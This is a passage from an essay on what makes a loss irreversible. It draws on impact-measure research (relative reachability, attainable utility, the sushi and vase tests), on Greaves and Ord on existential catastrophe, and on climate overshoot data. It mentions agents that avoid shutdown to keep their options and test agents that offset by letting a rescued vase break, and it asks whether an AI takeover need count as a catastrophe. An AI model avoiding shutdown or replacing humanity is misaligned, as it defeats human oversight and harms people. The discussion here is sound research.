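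Equal weights cause a different problem, because relative reachability then counts lost access to any state as a loss, even a state that nobody should want to reach. In the table, nearly half of extinction's score of 0.74 comes from lost access to collapse and tyranny. If a modeler split tyranny into ten varieties, all equally easy to enter and equally hard to leave, lost access to bad states would make up about 84 percent of the score. Likewise, a reform that made it impossible to bring back slavery would count as a loss.

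Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value access to some states much more than to others, and suggest weighting each state, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback. If only the open world and the contented world count, and they count equally, the scores (with γ = 0.9) become about 0.26 for the collapse, 0.87 for the tyranny, 0.05 for the contented world and 0.95 for extinction. These scores look more sensible, but they depend on treating the contented world as a good place, which the test case left open. If all the weight goes to the open world, the formula becomes plain unreachability again. In the 2020 paper's terms, plain reversibility is the case where the only future task is to get back to the start.

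The contented world's low score has another cause. The formula uses the best policy for reaching each destination, so it assumes that people try to leave, even though they are described as not wanting to. If there were instead only a 1 percent chance each century that they try, and they always succeeded when they did, the reachability of the open world under their actual policy would be 0.083, the same as for the tyranny.

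*Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) measures reachability without assuming that the agent follows the best policy. It uses an agent that acts at random, and trains a function to assign higher values to states that tend to come later. Broken vases come after intact ones under nearly any policy, so the function gives them higher values. The paper mentions an exception, kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. Someone who watched only a kintsugi master might conclude that pots naturally become whole, so the paper uses random actions to keep such special skill out of the measure. The best-policy formula, by contrast, counts a break as reversible if even one available policy would mend it. That suits someone who asks what people are able to undo, but a forecaster would want to know how likely they are to do so.

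### Counting only the desirable states

One can divide states into desirable and undesirable ones instead of weighting each state. *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states* (Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues, 2016) does this for the Earth system, and *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) restates the framework in terms of reachability. Both papers distinguish what the system does by default from what people can make it do through management. People can usually influence the climate, for instance, but not fully control it.

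Kittel and colleagues illustrate the framework with ducklings on a river. The current carries them downstream unless they swim against it, and they can't swim up a waterfall. Their nest is a "shelter", where they can stay safe forever without effort. In a "backwater", they can also stay safe forever, but they must keep swimming because a waterfall blocks their way to the nest. The worst regions are "trenches", from which the ducklings can never return to the desirable part of the river.

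A trench comes close to what people usually fear when they call an outcome irreversible. Extinction is a trench if every desirable state contains people. The permanent abolition of slavery is not, because people can still reach every desirable state. The contented world is a shelter if it is desirable and sustains itself. These categories are all-or-nothing, because Kittel and colleagues count a state as reachable if some course of management leads there in finite time, however long. Their model contains no probabilities, so it does not naturally classify a tyranny with a 1 percent chance of ending.

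The framework does account for the harm of passing through bad states, which the reachability formula omits. From regions that Kittel and colleagues call "lakes", the only way to a shelter leads through undesirable territory. People there can either stay in a good state by managing it forever or accept a bad period to reach lasting safety. Krakovna and colleagues mention a similar gap in their own measure, which includes the time a route takes but not the harm done along the way. If the tyranny's subjects could end it within a century only by a war that killed half of them, the formula would count this as one quick step.

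### Goals instead of states

People usually care about a state because of what they can do in it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) therefore replaces the list of states with a list of goals. Each goal is a reward function, a rule that gives points for being in certain states or taking certain actions. The attainable utility of a goal is the largest discounted total of points the agent could expect if it pursued that goal from then on. The paper measures an action's impact by comparing each goal's attainable utility after the action with its attainable utility after doing nothing, then adding up the differences.

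Relative reachability is a special case with one goal for each state, which is to be in that state. Several states may serve other goals, and people can meet those goals to different degrees. Doctors might cure malaria in the open world, the contented world or even under the tyranny, but probably not after the collapse. So a list of medical goals would make the collapse look worse than the tyranny, while a list of political goals would make it look better.

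In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) write both measures as versions of one formula, Σ w f(V(b) − V(x)). *V* is how well the agent can do by some standard, starting from the baseline *b* or the present state *x*, and *w* is the weight of that standard. The function *f* determines whether only losses count, as in relative reachability, or gains as well.

Turner and colleagues count both gains and losses in what an agent can achieve, for a reason specific to machines. An agent that avoids a planned shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) keeps this feature on the grounds that it helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. For a definition of irreversibility, counting gains seems wrong. The discovery of penicillin greatly changed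 what people could achieve, but it didn't take away anything they might later have wanted back.

Turner and colleagues tested their agent in an environment modeled on Box, where both it and an agent using relative reachability kept the crate out of the corner. They had generated their agent's goals at random, so the goals contained no information about crates or damage, yet as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Their explanation is that an action that ruins the agent's prospects for one goal tends to harm its prospects for many others. An agent can therefore often keep open the option of pursuing the right goal without knowing what that goal is.

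This resembles Bostrom's case for preserving humanity's ability to steer while people are still unsure where to go. The evidence is modest because it comes from small grids with a single agent. Human goals also conflict in ways that random goals on a grid may not. A change that helps a ruling party stay in power reduces everyone else's ability to remove it, so anyone trying to preserve "options in general" still has to decide whose options to preserve.

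### Potential as the best future still possible

Definitions of existential catastrophe usually refer to lost potential. One precise definition of potential, closely related to reachability, equates humanity's potential at a given time with the value of the best future that is still possible. Ord considers this definition in a note, and Greaves examines and rejects it.

Defining potential by which futures are still possible is attractive because it makes any fall in potential irreversible by definition. A future that is impossible today presumably can't become possible tomorrow, so potential can stay the same or fall, but never rise. Greaves gives the example of someone who decides to skip a party and so loses the chance of a lifelong relationship with a person they would have met there. On this definition, an existential catastrophe is a very large fall in potential.

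Potential measured by the best possible future may never fall. The person who skipped the party might still meet the same soulmate on a train. And if Greaves's quantum fluctuation counts as a possibility, the best possible future is as good after extinction as before, so extinction would not be an existential catastrophe. In the five-state model, extinction is absorbing only because the model assumes no return from it. A return chance of one in a trillion trillion per century would barely change the discounted scores, but it would leave this kind of potential intact. With γ = 1 and unlimited time, it would also make extinction fully reversible, which is another reason to distrust that setting.

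Greaves has a second objection, which applies even if such freak events are ruled out. It is based on her "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", a world regime that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing before humanity dies out. This is the total chance, whereas the tyranny in the model has a 1 percent chance in every century. Greaves's figure would result if, for example, each century brought a 0.01 percent chance of escape and a 0.99 percent chance of extinction.

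With γ = 1, the reachability of the open world under the dictatorship in Greaves's example is 0.01, which is a fair description. But the best future still possible is as good as it was before the takeover, because the escape might happen. If potential means the best future still possible, the takeover destroys almost none of it, and Greaves concludes that this reading of potential must be wrong.

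To compare the two approaches, suppose the best possible future is worth 2,000, the open world's future is worth 1,000 on average, and a future spent entirely under the regime is worth 5. The takeover reduces the expected value from 1,000 to about 15, of which 10 comes from the 1 percent chance of returning to the open world. The value of the best possible future stays at 2,000. If the regime later eliminates the chance of return, the expected value drops from 15 to 5, while the value of the best possible future falls from 2,000 to 5. Someone who relied on the best possible future would date the catastrophe to this second loss, when 98.5 percent of the expected value had already gone.

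Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count two existential catastrophes here, since each event destroys most of the expected value that remained at the time. They conclude that potential "isn't binary". Greaves agrees that probabilities matter, and thinks that potential, properly understood, is equivalent to expected value.

She also considers a compromise that defines potential as the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Of the readings she discusses, this is the closest to the reachability formula, which also combines probabilities with a best policy. She objects that assuming the best course of action excludes many scenarios, including permanent dictatorships, that worry people precisely because they don't expect humanity to act well.

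How far this objection applies to the five-state model depends on who is assumed to follow the best policy. The tyranny's 1 percent chance per century reflects only the efforts of its subjects, with the rulers treated as an external obstacle. If the rulers also follow the best policy, they can resign, and the reachability of the open world rises from 0.083 to 0.9.

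## The baseline: compared with what

How much people have lost depends on what the present is compared with. Suppose a village lake held 1,000 trout in 2000. The water has warmed since then, so the lake would hold only 700 today even without fishing. The village did fish it, and about 400 trout remained at the start of this year. If the villagers had stopped fishing then, there would now be 420. They kept fishing, and there are now 380. With lighter fishing since 2000, and trees along the banks to keep the water cool, there would be 950.

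Four baselines give four answers to how many trout the village has lost:

- Starting state: the state of the world when the party began to act. Compared with the lake in 2000, the loss is 620 trout.
- Inaction: the state the world would be in now if the party had never acted. Compared with a lake the village never fished, the loss is 320.
- Stepwise inaction: the state the world would be in now if the party had acted as it did until its latest step and then done nothing. If a step is a year, the loss is 40.
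- Best course: the state the world would be in now if the party had followed the best policy open to it from the beginning. The loss is 570.

If restocking can bring the lake to at most 800 trout within ten years, the loss is irreversible on that timescale when measured against the starting state or the best course, but reversible when measured against either inaction baseline. Only the best-course baseline requires a standard for ranking outcomes.

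### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting-state, inaction and stepwise baselines on artificial agents. At each step, an agent received its reward for the task minus a penalty equal to its deviation from the baseline multiplied by a weight. An agent could therefore still benefit from a deliberate irreversible act, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if the reward was large enough to outweigh the penalty.

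In the sushi test, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. It should leave the dish alone. But once the customer eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it. Under a starting-state baseline, the agent is penalized for that loss even though the customer caused it, so it does better by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. It doesn't arise under the inaction and stepwise baselines, because the customer would also have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

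In the vase test, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. Under an inaction baseline, some agents took the vase off, collected the points, and then put it back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It happens because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent keeps being penalized until the vase breaks. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

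The stepwise comparison needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a vase on its way to breaking, so the agent never pays. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two imagined futures. In one, the agent puts the vase on the belt and does nothing afterward. In the other, it does nothing at all. They give each future a value,

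RV = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + ...),

where V₀ is how well the agent could do by some standard now, V₁ is how well it could do after one step of inaction, and so on. The penalty depends on the difference between the two values of RV. If γ is 0.9 and the vase breaks two steps later, the penalty is 81 percent of what it would be for breaking the vase at once. If it breaks fifty steps later, the figure is about half of 1 percent, so an effect that takes long enough to arrive almost disappears.

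The results for relative reachability, counting only losses of access, were as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test | Box test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails: takes the sushi | Passes | Passes |
| Inaction, with γ = 0.99 | Passes | Fails: puts the vase back | Passes |
| Inaction, with γ = 1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stepwise inaction, with either γ | Passes | Passes | Passes |

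Attainable utility, which measures access to goals instead of states, also passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. Plain unreachability passed the sushi test with the starting-state baseline, but only because the moving belt made the starting state unreachable whatever the agent did, so the penalty never varied.

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test, so the penalties caused the bad behavior. The researchers tried eight weights for each penalty in each test and kept the best. The failures are more convincing because none of the weights prevented them, but keeping the best weight may make the combinations that passed look better than they are.

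### The same mistakes on a larger scale

For a historical example of interference, suppose an international body had set out in 1780 to prevent irreversible changes, with the world of 1780 as its baseline. A lasting abolition of slavery would have counted as a departure from that baseline no matter who brought it about, so the body would have had a reason to obstruct the abolitionists. A government makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if it tries to preserve a mountain people's way of life by forbidding their children to move to the city.

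A space agency that deflects an asteroid illustrates offsetting. If the agency had done nothing, most people would be dead and the cities would be in ruins. The rescue is an enormous deviation when judged by distance from that world, and the agency could reduce the deviation by wrecking the cities itself. People sometimes measure damage by distance from an untouched world. Setting γ to 1 solves the problem, because people could still wreck the cities and so have not lost access to any outcome. But that setting also made the enforced tyranny count as fully reversible.

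Some offsetting is welcome. In Naiff and Goel's example, a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries ought to close it again. They are more worried about undoing changes made long ago, because other people may have built on them. Removing an eighty-year-old dam might bring back the river, but it would also take water from the farms that depend on the reservoir.

Buried waste illustrates the stepwise baseline's problem with delayed effects. A factory that buries drums of chemicals does no visible harm that year. When the drums leak forty years later, they are already part of the baseline for every decision anyone can still make. To account for the leak, someone has to look ahead at the time of the burial and give distant effects more than 0.5 percent of their full weight.

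Past losses also drop out of a stepwise comparison. In the year the tyranny takes over, the loss is huge. In later years the comparison is with a world the regime already rules, so its continued rule adds little to the measured loss. This is reasonable if the aim is to hold an agent responsible once for each act, but it doesn't measure what the regime's subjects have lost. Greaves finds a similar difficulty in defining catastrophes by expected value. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone knows it, by 2023 the takeover is part of any estimate of the future, and supposing that it happened doesn't change the estimate. One answer she suggests is to judge the event by the evidence available before it occurred. The equivalent for irreversibility is to set the baseline at a fixed date.

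### Humanity has no "do nothing" option

In these experiments, "doing nothing" is defined as a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A company or a government can do something similar by not building a dam, but humanity as a whole cannot. If everyone stopped acting for a month, crops would rot, power stations would fail and a great many people would die, so almost anything people do looks harmless by comparison.

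Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the same problem with the example of a car on a winding road. If the agent stops driving, the car crashes, and compared with that crash, spilling coffee on the seats incurs no penalty. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) point out in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent might even conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

A better default for the car would be to follow the road, although Krakovna and colleagues admit that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general. For humanity, the nearest equivalent is to continue present policies. But these include holding elections, funding research and building weapons, all of which will change the policies themselves. This baseline therefore requires a forecast, and people who disagree about the forecast will disagree about what we would lose by departing from it.

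Krakovna and colleagues also mention a proposal to compare the world with one in which the agent was never switched on. For humanity, that would be an Earth on which people never evolved. Extinction would bring the planet closer to this baseline, so the baseline is unsuitable for anyone who regards extinction as a loss.

The analogy has another weakness. The agent should leave the sushi alone because the customer is another person with a right to eat lunch. Humanity as a whole has no other people to interfere with, so the lesson about interference applies to parties within humanity, such as a government deciding whether to block a change that other people want.

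### Histories with no single alternative

Even a party that can refrain from acting may not know what would have happened if it had refrained. Greaves imagines someone who helps a stranger cross the road. This slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later it leads to a permanent dictatorship. Not helping could just as easily have led to one. If an inaction baseline means the one history that would have occurred without the help, the helper may have caused an existential catastrophe, but nobody could have known.

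Wainwright and Eckersley faced a small version of this problem in SafeLife, a test environment based on John Conway's Game of Life. Each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a living square dies if it has fewer than two living neighbors or more than three. Under these rules, a tiny change can produce a completely different pattern. Some boards also contain a "spawner" that creates living squares at random. The agent has to build or remove patterns without disturbing others more than necessary.

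Since no single state could serve as the inaction baseline, Wainwright and Eckersley used a distribution of states. They let a copy of the board run without the agent and recorded 1,000 successive states, starting at the time the agent would have finished. They recorded another 1,000 states after the agent's own run. For each set, they calculated how often each kind of living square appeared at each place. They then measured how much of this frequency would have to be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

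This method distinguishes lasting damage from mere difference. Some boards contain random patterns that regrow after a disturbance and regular, oscillating patterns that do not. An agent that walks through a random region changes nearly every later state there, but the long-run frequencies recover, which they don't if it breaks an oscillating pattern. The method has some background noise, since two runs without any agent still differ by roughly 10 percent of the average number of randomly changing squares.

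The same approach works better for a civilization than searching for the one true alternative. A modeler might find that nuclear war occurs in 100 of 1,000 simulated histories without a certain treaty, and in 60 of 1,000 with it. The treaty then lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, even though nobody could look at a peaceful century and tell whether the treaty caused the peace.

But Wainwright and Eckersley could sample the alternatives from one long run only because they assumed that SafeLife is approximately ergodic when the agent isn't acting. This means that a long enough run shows the possible states in about the same proportions as many separate runs would. They argue that the assumption is safe on a small board, where patterns quickly settle down or keep regrowing. It fails for any history that can end in extinction, because a run that ends there doesn't show what would have happened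 in the other runs. Other irreversible outcomes also prevent one long history from standing in for many. Historians have only one history, so the 1,000 histories would have to come from a model of society that nobody yet has.

### Losses that happen anyway

Some losses will occur whatever people do, and the largest comes from the expansion of space. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal sent from Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Anything farther away recedes too fast for light to catch up. The reachable region contains about 20 billion galaxies, but its radius shrinks by about one light-year a year, putting about three more galaxies permanently out of reach annually.

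The reachable region is shrinking slowly relative to its size. It loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, so it will take 50 million years to shrink by 1 percent. After a billion years, about 20 percent of the galaxies will be out of reach. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, which gravity holds together, will remain reachable. Ships limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about a thousandth as much matter, but the proportion lost to delay would be much the same.

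Under known physics, no technology could bring a lost galaxy back within reach. Whether humanity has lost anything, though, depends on the baseline. Humanity loses three galaxies a year compared with the starting state, but none compared with inaction, because they would have receded even if people had never existed. Compared with the best available course, it loses nothing yet, because nobody today can launch a ship to settle the galaxies that will move out of reach this year. Once intergalactic ships exist, every year without a launch will count as a loss. Whether that would be a reason to hurry is a separate question, and Ord argues in *The Precipice* that what matters is the share of reachable galaxies lost, which is small.

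These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. If the expansion permanently stopped accelerating, the reachable distance would have no finite limit, and galaxies that now seem lost would still be reachable. *The Status of Single Scalar Field Dark Energy* (García-García, Ferreira and Wolf, 2026) reviews the evidence that dark energy is changing. The strength of that evidence originally ranged from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which catalog of exploding stars researchers used. (Chance alone would produce a 3-sigma result about once in 370 tries.) Recalibrating one catalog lowered the 4.2-sigma result to 3.2, and one broad analysis of the data found no evidence of change.

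*Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether the expansion is accelerating even now. Under one common model of changing dark energy, data from the Planck satellite and the DESI galaxy survey do not clearly establish that it is, though another combination of data gives much stronger evidence of acceleration. Neither result shows what dark energy will do over billions of years, and a changing density could still produce a finite limit. Ord's numbers remain a reasonable guide, but the claim that these galaxies are gone forever is less certain than it sounds.

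Human extinction is also unavoidable in the very long run, as Greaves notes, because the universe will eventually run down. She therefore counts only "premature" extinction as a catastrophe. That word needs its own baseline, since an event is premature only relative to a later date. That date could be when humanity would otherwise have died out or the latest that physics allows, and the two might be trillions of years apart.

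Pols and Romijn (2013), in *Irreversible Social Change*, imagine that the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and people can save the antelopes only by killing the tigers. Something irreversible will happen either way, so Pols and Romijn conclude that irreversibility gives no reason to prefer either choice. They want the concept to apply only where a change clearly departs from a stable status quo.

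Their conclusion fits a starting-state baseline, on which one species is lost in either case. An inaction baseline counts only killing the tigers as a loss, because the antelopes would die out if nobody acted. This favors whichever species would have survived without intervention, which seems arbitrary. Their conclusion also depends on the two losses being the same size. If the tigers have no other prey, they will starve after eating the last antelope, and doing nothing will lead to the loss of two species instead of one.

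The requirement of a stable status quo may suit ecosystems, but it is hard to apply to civilizations, whose technology and institutions keep changing. It would cover the end of slavery, which had been a fairly stable institution for thousands of years, more easily than the effects of a new weapon introduced during an arms race.

### Options that humanity never gains

If people never settle other planets, they will not have lost anything they once had, so it is unclear whether this would be an irreversible loss. Pols and Romijn define an irreversible change as one that destroys something with no substitute, or creates something with no equivalent, such as nuclear waste. A settlement that never exists is neither destroyed nor created, so its absence does not meet their definition.

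Greaves reaches a similar result by considering what counts as an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement beyond Earth would be an event, perhaps an enormously good one, but she calls never founding any a "non-event", so it might not count as a catastrophe even if the loss were just as great. She adds that an event that made settlement much less likely could still be a catastrophe.

The best-course baseline gives the opposite answer. If settling space was the best thing people could have done, their failure to do it is a loss. But Pols and Romijn observe that every choice rules out others, as when a child who goes to school misses the benefits of play and sports during those hours. If every missed benefit counts as an irreversible loss, every choice causes one. The contented world would count as a loss too if a better world had been open to its people, even if they had kept everything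 they ever had.

Comparing what people can reach is more useful than comparing what they have. There are no settlements on other planets today, but people may be able to build some. A future generation that has burned the fuel or lost the knowledge it would need would also have no settlements, but it would have lost the prospect of building them. A society that could settle space but never does loses nothing in this sense until its last opportunity passes.

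Such a loss can happen without any single notable event. If the chance of ever settling space falls by 2 percent of its current value each decade, no single decade looks disastrous, but after about 350 years half of the original chance has gone. Under one definition Greaves considers, an existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if the expected value of the future falls by a large enough fraction between them. She treats both 50 and 90 percent as possible thresholds. If nearly all of the future's value depended on settling space, the slow decline would be a catastrophe over 350 years at the lower threshold, whether or not anybody had caused it, but not over any one decade.

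### Worthy successors

The distinction between what exists and what remains possible also matters if another kind of being replaces humans. The disappearance of *Homo sapiens* is clearly a loss compared with today's world, but Greaves thinks this comparison focuses too much on the species. In her view, it would not in itself be a cause for concern if humans evolved into a new species. From an impartial point of view, a takeover by a different kind of being, whether or not people had created it, need not be a catastrophe either, so long as that being had the intelligence and sentience that make humans special. She allows that even an artificial intelligence without feelings could be an acceptable successor if it created large numbers of beings with good lives.

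Ord's definition of existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* is similarly broad, since he counts any new moral agents that people give rise to as part of "humanity". But in *The Edges of Our Universe*, he considers a civilization that spreads across the galaxies while its values drift far from its original aims. He writes that we might be tempted to say it had not survived and that one or more new civilizations had replaced it. He leaves open whether this would generally be for the better.

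The inaction baseline makes slow replacement look less like a loss. Over a few million years, evolution would probably change humans a great deal even if nobody tried to change them, so inaction would not keep them as they are now. A sudden replacement in the next century is different, because without it there would still be people much like us.

On the best-course baseline, a takeover that ended humanity was a loss if humans and their successors could have lived side by side and the result would have been better, even if the successors flourished. Greaves's impartial test depends only on whether the successors have what made humans valuable, so under that test a takeover may not count as a catastrophe even if humans did not have to disappear.

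## With what means: present, future and merely possible technology

People who agree on what was lost and on the baseline can still disagree about whether the loss can be reversed, because they assume different technology. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it charred hundreds of papyrus scrolls in a villa at Herculaneum. Excavators who found them in the 1750s ruined many by trying to unroll them, and a scholar of the time could fairly have called the texts lost. Researchers have since read passages inside unopened scrolls by X-raying them and flattening the images on a computer.

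### Four readings of "people can undo it"

The claim that people can undo an outcome has at least four readings, depending on the means that count:

- Present means: the tools people now use, at roughly the scale on which they use them.
- Attainable means: tools the party could acquire in time, including ones it would first have to invent or build.
- Possible means: any tools that the laws of physics allow.
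- Natural recovery: no tools at all, only what happens if people leave the thing alone.

In 1755 the charring of the scrolls was irreversible by present means and by natural recovery. It was also irreversible by attainable means if the deadline was fifty years, but not if it was three hundred.

In the formula given earlier, each reading supplies a different set *A* of actions. A party with tools can still leave a thing alone, and a party that acquires new tools can usually go on using its old ones. So for any one outcome and time limit, the best chances of restoring what was lost fall in a fixed order:

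P(natural recovery) ≤ P(present means) ≤ P(attainable means) ≤ P(possible means).

All readings therefore count an outcome as reversible if nature will reverse it and as irreversible if no possible tool could. Most disputes concern outcomes in between. The order holds only if the party keeps the tools it has, and it may lose them in a disaster.

Both IPCC definitions given earlier count only natural recovery, and the fifth report puts the timescale of interest at centuries to millennia. Leaving out technology suits a report on climate physics because scientists can apply the definition without forecasting what engineers will invent.

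Pols and Romijn use the attainable reading, under which a change is irreversible for a party only if that party "does not have and is unable to acquire the capacities and resources" to undo it. They reject the possible reading, because they call the melting of the Greenland ice sheet irreversible for humanity even though they say it would be perfectly reversible with unlimited time and resources. Buhr and colleagues reprint a definition from soil science that combines two readings, under which soil damage is irreversible on a human timescale if it resists both natural recovery and the available cleanup methods.

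### Why the verdict needs a date

Since technology changes, an outcome that is irreversible by present means in one century can be reversible in the next. Buhr and colleagues cite de-extinction as showing that irreversibility can depend, at least in theory, on people's motives and technology. A reversible outcome can also become irreversible. If the last engineers who know how to repair a dam die without training anyone, a crack they could have repaired becomes irreversible by present means.

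A verdict about attainable means needs two dates, the date it is made and the deadline for reversal. "Irreversible by 2100, as judged in 2026" is a forecast that can be reasonable and still turn out false. The scholar of 1755 was right about the tools of 1755, but without the dates, nobody could tell whether X-ray scanning had refuted the verdict or only made it out of date.

### Burnt texts and demolished buildings

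If any physically possible tool counts, very little is irreversible. With enough energy, people could refreeze an ice sheet or turn carbon dioxide back into fuel. The exceptions are lost information and, if the usual picture of the expanding universe is right, the galaxies already out of reach.

If a city demolishes a railway station but keeps the architect's plans, builders can put up the same station again because the record of how to arrange the bricks survives. If a fire burns the only manuscript of a poem, people want back the arrangement of the letters, since the paper and ink are worth almost nothing. A machine that could print any page would not help, because nobody could tell it which page to print. There are 27¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³¹, possible pages of 1,000 characters using 26 letters and a space, and they include every misquotation of the poem as well as the poem itself.

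Physicists generally think that the basic laws of nature preserve information. If so, the ash, smoke, heat and light from a burning page together still determine what was written on it. But some of the light leaves the Earth, and nothing sent after it can catch up. So almost certainly no possible technology could recover a thoroughly burnt page, though a charred one may still be legible.

The difference depends on whether the information survives, not on whether the lost thing is a building or a text. A temple that nobody ever drew or described is as lost as the poem, and burning one copy of a printed novel destroys no information. But rebuilding the station from plans would not satisfy someone who values its original stones.

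Pols and Romijn give the example of a language that dies with its last speaker as a change that even all of humanity could not reverse. Human extinction would be a mixed case, because preserved DNA might allow some later civilization to make human bodies but would not contain anyone's memories or any unrecorded songs.

### Warming past a target and back

Among the five test cases, technology matters most for extinction and collapse. It also matters for climate change, where scientists have calculated in some detail what people could undo.

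"Overshoot" means letting the world warm past a target, then cooling it by removing carbon dioxide from the air. The usual target, from the 2015 Paris Agreement, is 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects the world to cross it within the next few years, according to Newcastle University's *Limiting Overshoot* (2026), which summarizes a UNEP report. In the most optimistic scenario, warming peaks at 1.8 °C. JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026) puts the lowest peak at around 1.7 °C.

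With natural recovery alone, such warming would last for centuries because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long. It is therefore irreversible in the IPCC's sense on a timescale such as a hundred years. If carbon removal counts, whether the warming is reversible depends on how much carbon dioxide people can remove. IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports that reversing each 0.1 °C would require permanently removing about five years' worth of current global emissions. So going from 1.8 °C back to 1.5 °C would require removing about fifteen years' worth.

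Present means fall far short of this. People now remove about 2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, nearly all of it by planting trees. In *Overconfidence in climate overshoot* (2024), Schleussner, Ganti and colleagues put removal by all other methods at about 2 million tonnes a year, which would have to grow more than a thousandfold by 2050. They also ran a simple climate model 2,237 times on an emissions path designed to peak near 1.5 °C, varying how strongly the climate responds. In a quarter of the runs, returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 required removing 400 billion tonnes or more. That would be nearly 10 billion tonnes every year after emissions reach net zero, according to Carbon Brief's *How to minimise the risks from overshooting the 1.5C limit*.

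It is harder to say how much carbon dioxide removal is attainable. In *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways*, Dodds, Vaughan and Hayman (2024) studied a path that peaks at 1.9 °C and returns to 1.5 °C by 2100, which requires removing up to 38 billion tonnes a year. They consider this technically feasible but unlikely in practice, partly because new forests and energy crops would compete for land with food and wildlife. In *The CDR gap*, Lamb, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) calculate that national pledges for 2050 fall 5.2 billion tonnes a year short of what the most ambitious 1.5 °C scenarios need.

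Carbon storage may also run out, since merely holding emissions at net zero could fill the estimated capacity of the world's sedimentary basins by 2200, according to the UNEP report as quoted in Eos' *The World Will Overshoot 1.5°C and Must Now Remove Carbon*. According to another passage, quoted by Argus Media, even optimistic growth in carbon removal is unlikely to reverse more than "a few tenths of a degree this century". If that is right, an overshoot of 0.3 °C may be reversible by 2100 with attainable means, but one of a full degree is not.

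### What comes back when the temperature does

A return to 1.5 °C would not by itself restore everything the warming had changed. Dodds and colleagues used a climate model to compare the path that peaks at 1.9 °C with one that never exceeds 1.5 °C. *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C* (Schuster, Maussion and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations of more than 200,000 mountain glaciers up to the year 2500 to compare a world that warms by 3 °C before returning to 1.5 °C with one that stabilizes at 1.5 °C. Schleussner and colleagues estimated sea levels in 2300 for overshoots of different lengths.

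| Effect | What happens once temperatures fall | Timescale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land temperature | Returns to the level without overshoot | By 2100 | Dodds and colleagues |
| Arctic sea ice | Starts to recover | By 2100 | Dodds and colleagues |
| Glaciers in steep, lower-latitude mountains | Almost regrow to the level without overshoot | By 2500 | Schuster and colleagues |
| Flatter glaciers at high latitudes | Do not regrow by 2500 | Probably millennia | Schuster and colleagues |
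| Sea level | Keeps rising, with about 40 cm extra by 2300 for each century of overshoot | Centuries to millennia | Schleussner and colleagues |
| Extinct species | Do not return | None | Dodds and colleagues |

The glaciers that almost regrow hold only about 5 percent of the world's glacier ice. Across all glaciers, the extra ice loss from the overshoot peaks at 16 percent of the 2020 ice and is still 11 percent in 2500. These figures come from a single climate model, so they describe one plausible outcome.

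All three comparisons use a world without overshoot as the baseline. A glacier counts as recovered when it reaches the size it would have had at 1.5 °C, even if that is much smaller than its size today. If the baseline were the glaciers of 2020, the loss would be larger and less reversible. Schuster and colleagues calculate that the world's glaciers would lose 30 percent of their 2020 mass by 2500 even if warming had stopped at 1.2 °C.

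Recovery can also do harm. A growing glacier holds back, as ice, water that would otherwise run into rivers, leaving less for people downstream. Schuster and colleagues call this reduced runoff "trough water". In Chile's Rapel basin it lasts more than 300 years. At its worst, runoff from the area that glaciers once covered is at most half its earlier level in the dry part of the melt season.

Cooling after the peak would still help. According to Schleussner and colleagues, if temperatures fall by 0.03 to 0.04 °C per decade after the peak, the sea in 2300 will be about 40 cm lower than if they had stayed at the peak. At that rate, reversing 0.3 °C of warming would take 75 to 100 years. People could therefore limit sea-level rise without being able to undo it, which we would miss if we only classed the rise as "reversible" or "irreversible".

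### Rebuilding industry after a collapse

The collapse to pre-industrial life raises the same question about means, but there is much less evidence to answer it. Survivors would have no working factories, so the loss of industry would be irreversible by present means. Whether they or their descendants could acquire the means to rebuild it depends on what the old civilization used up and what it left behind.

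In 2002, Bostrom feared that people might be unable to climb back if the most easily exploited coal, oil and minerals were gone, but added that preserved information about our technology could make a rebirth easier. Ord is more optimistic in *The Precipice*. He points out that civilizations have been founded independently at least seven times, and thinks that depletion has probably made rebuilding easier overall, since reforging iron from old railings takes less work than smelting it from ore. He expects coal to be easier to reach, through abandoned mines and reserves, than it was in the 18th century.

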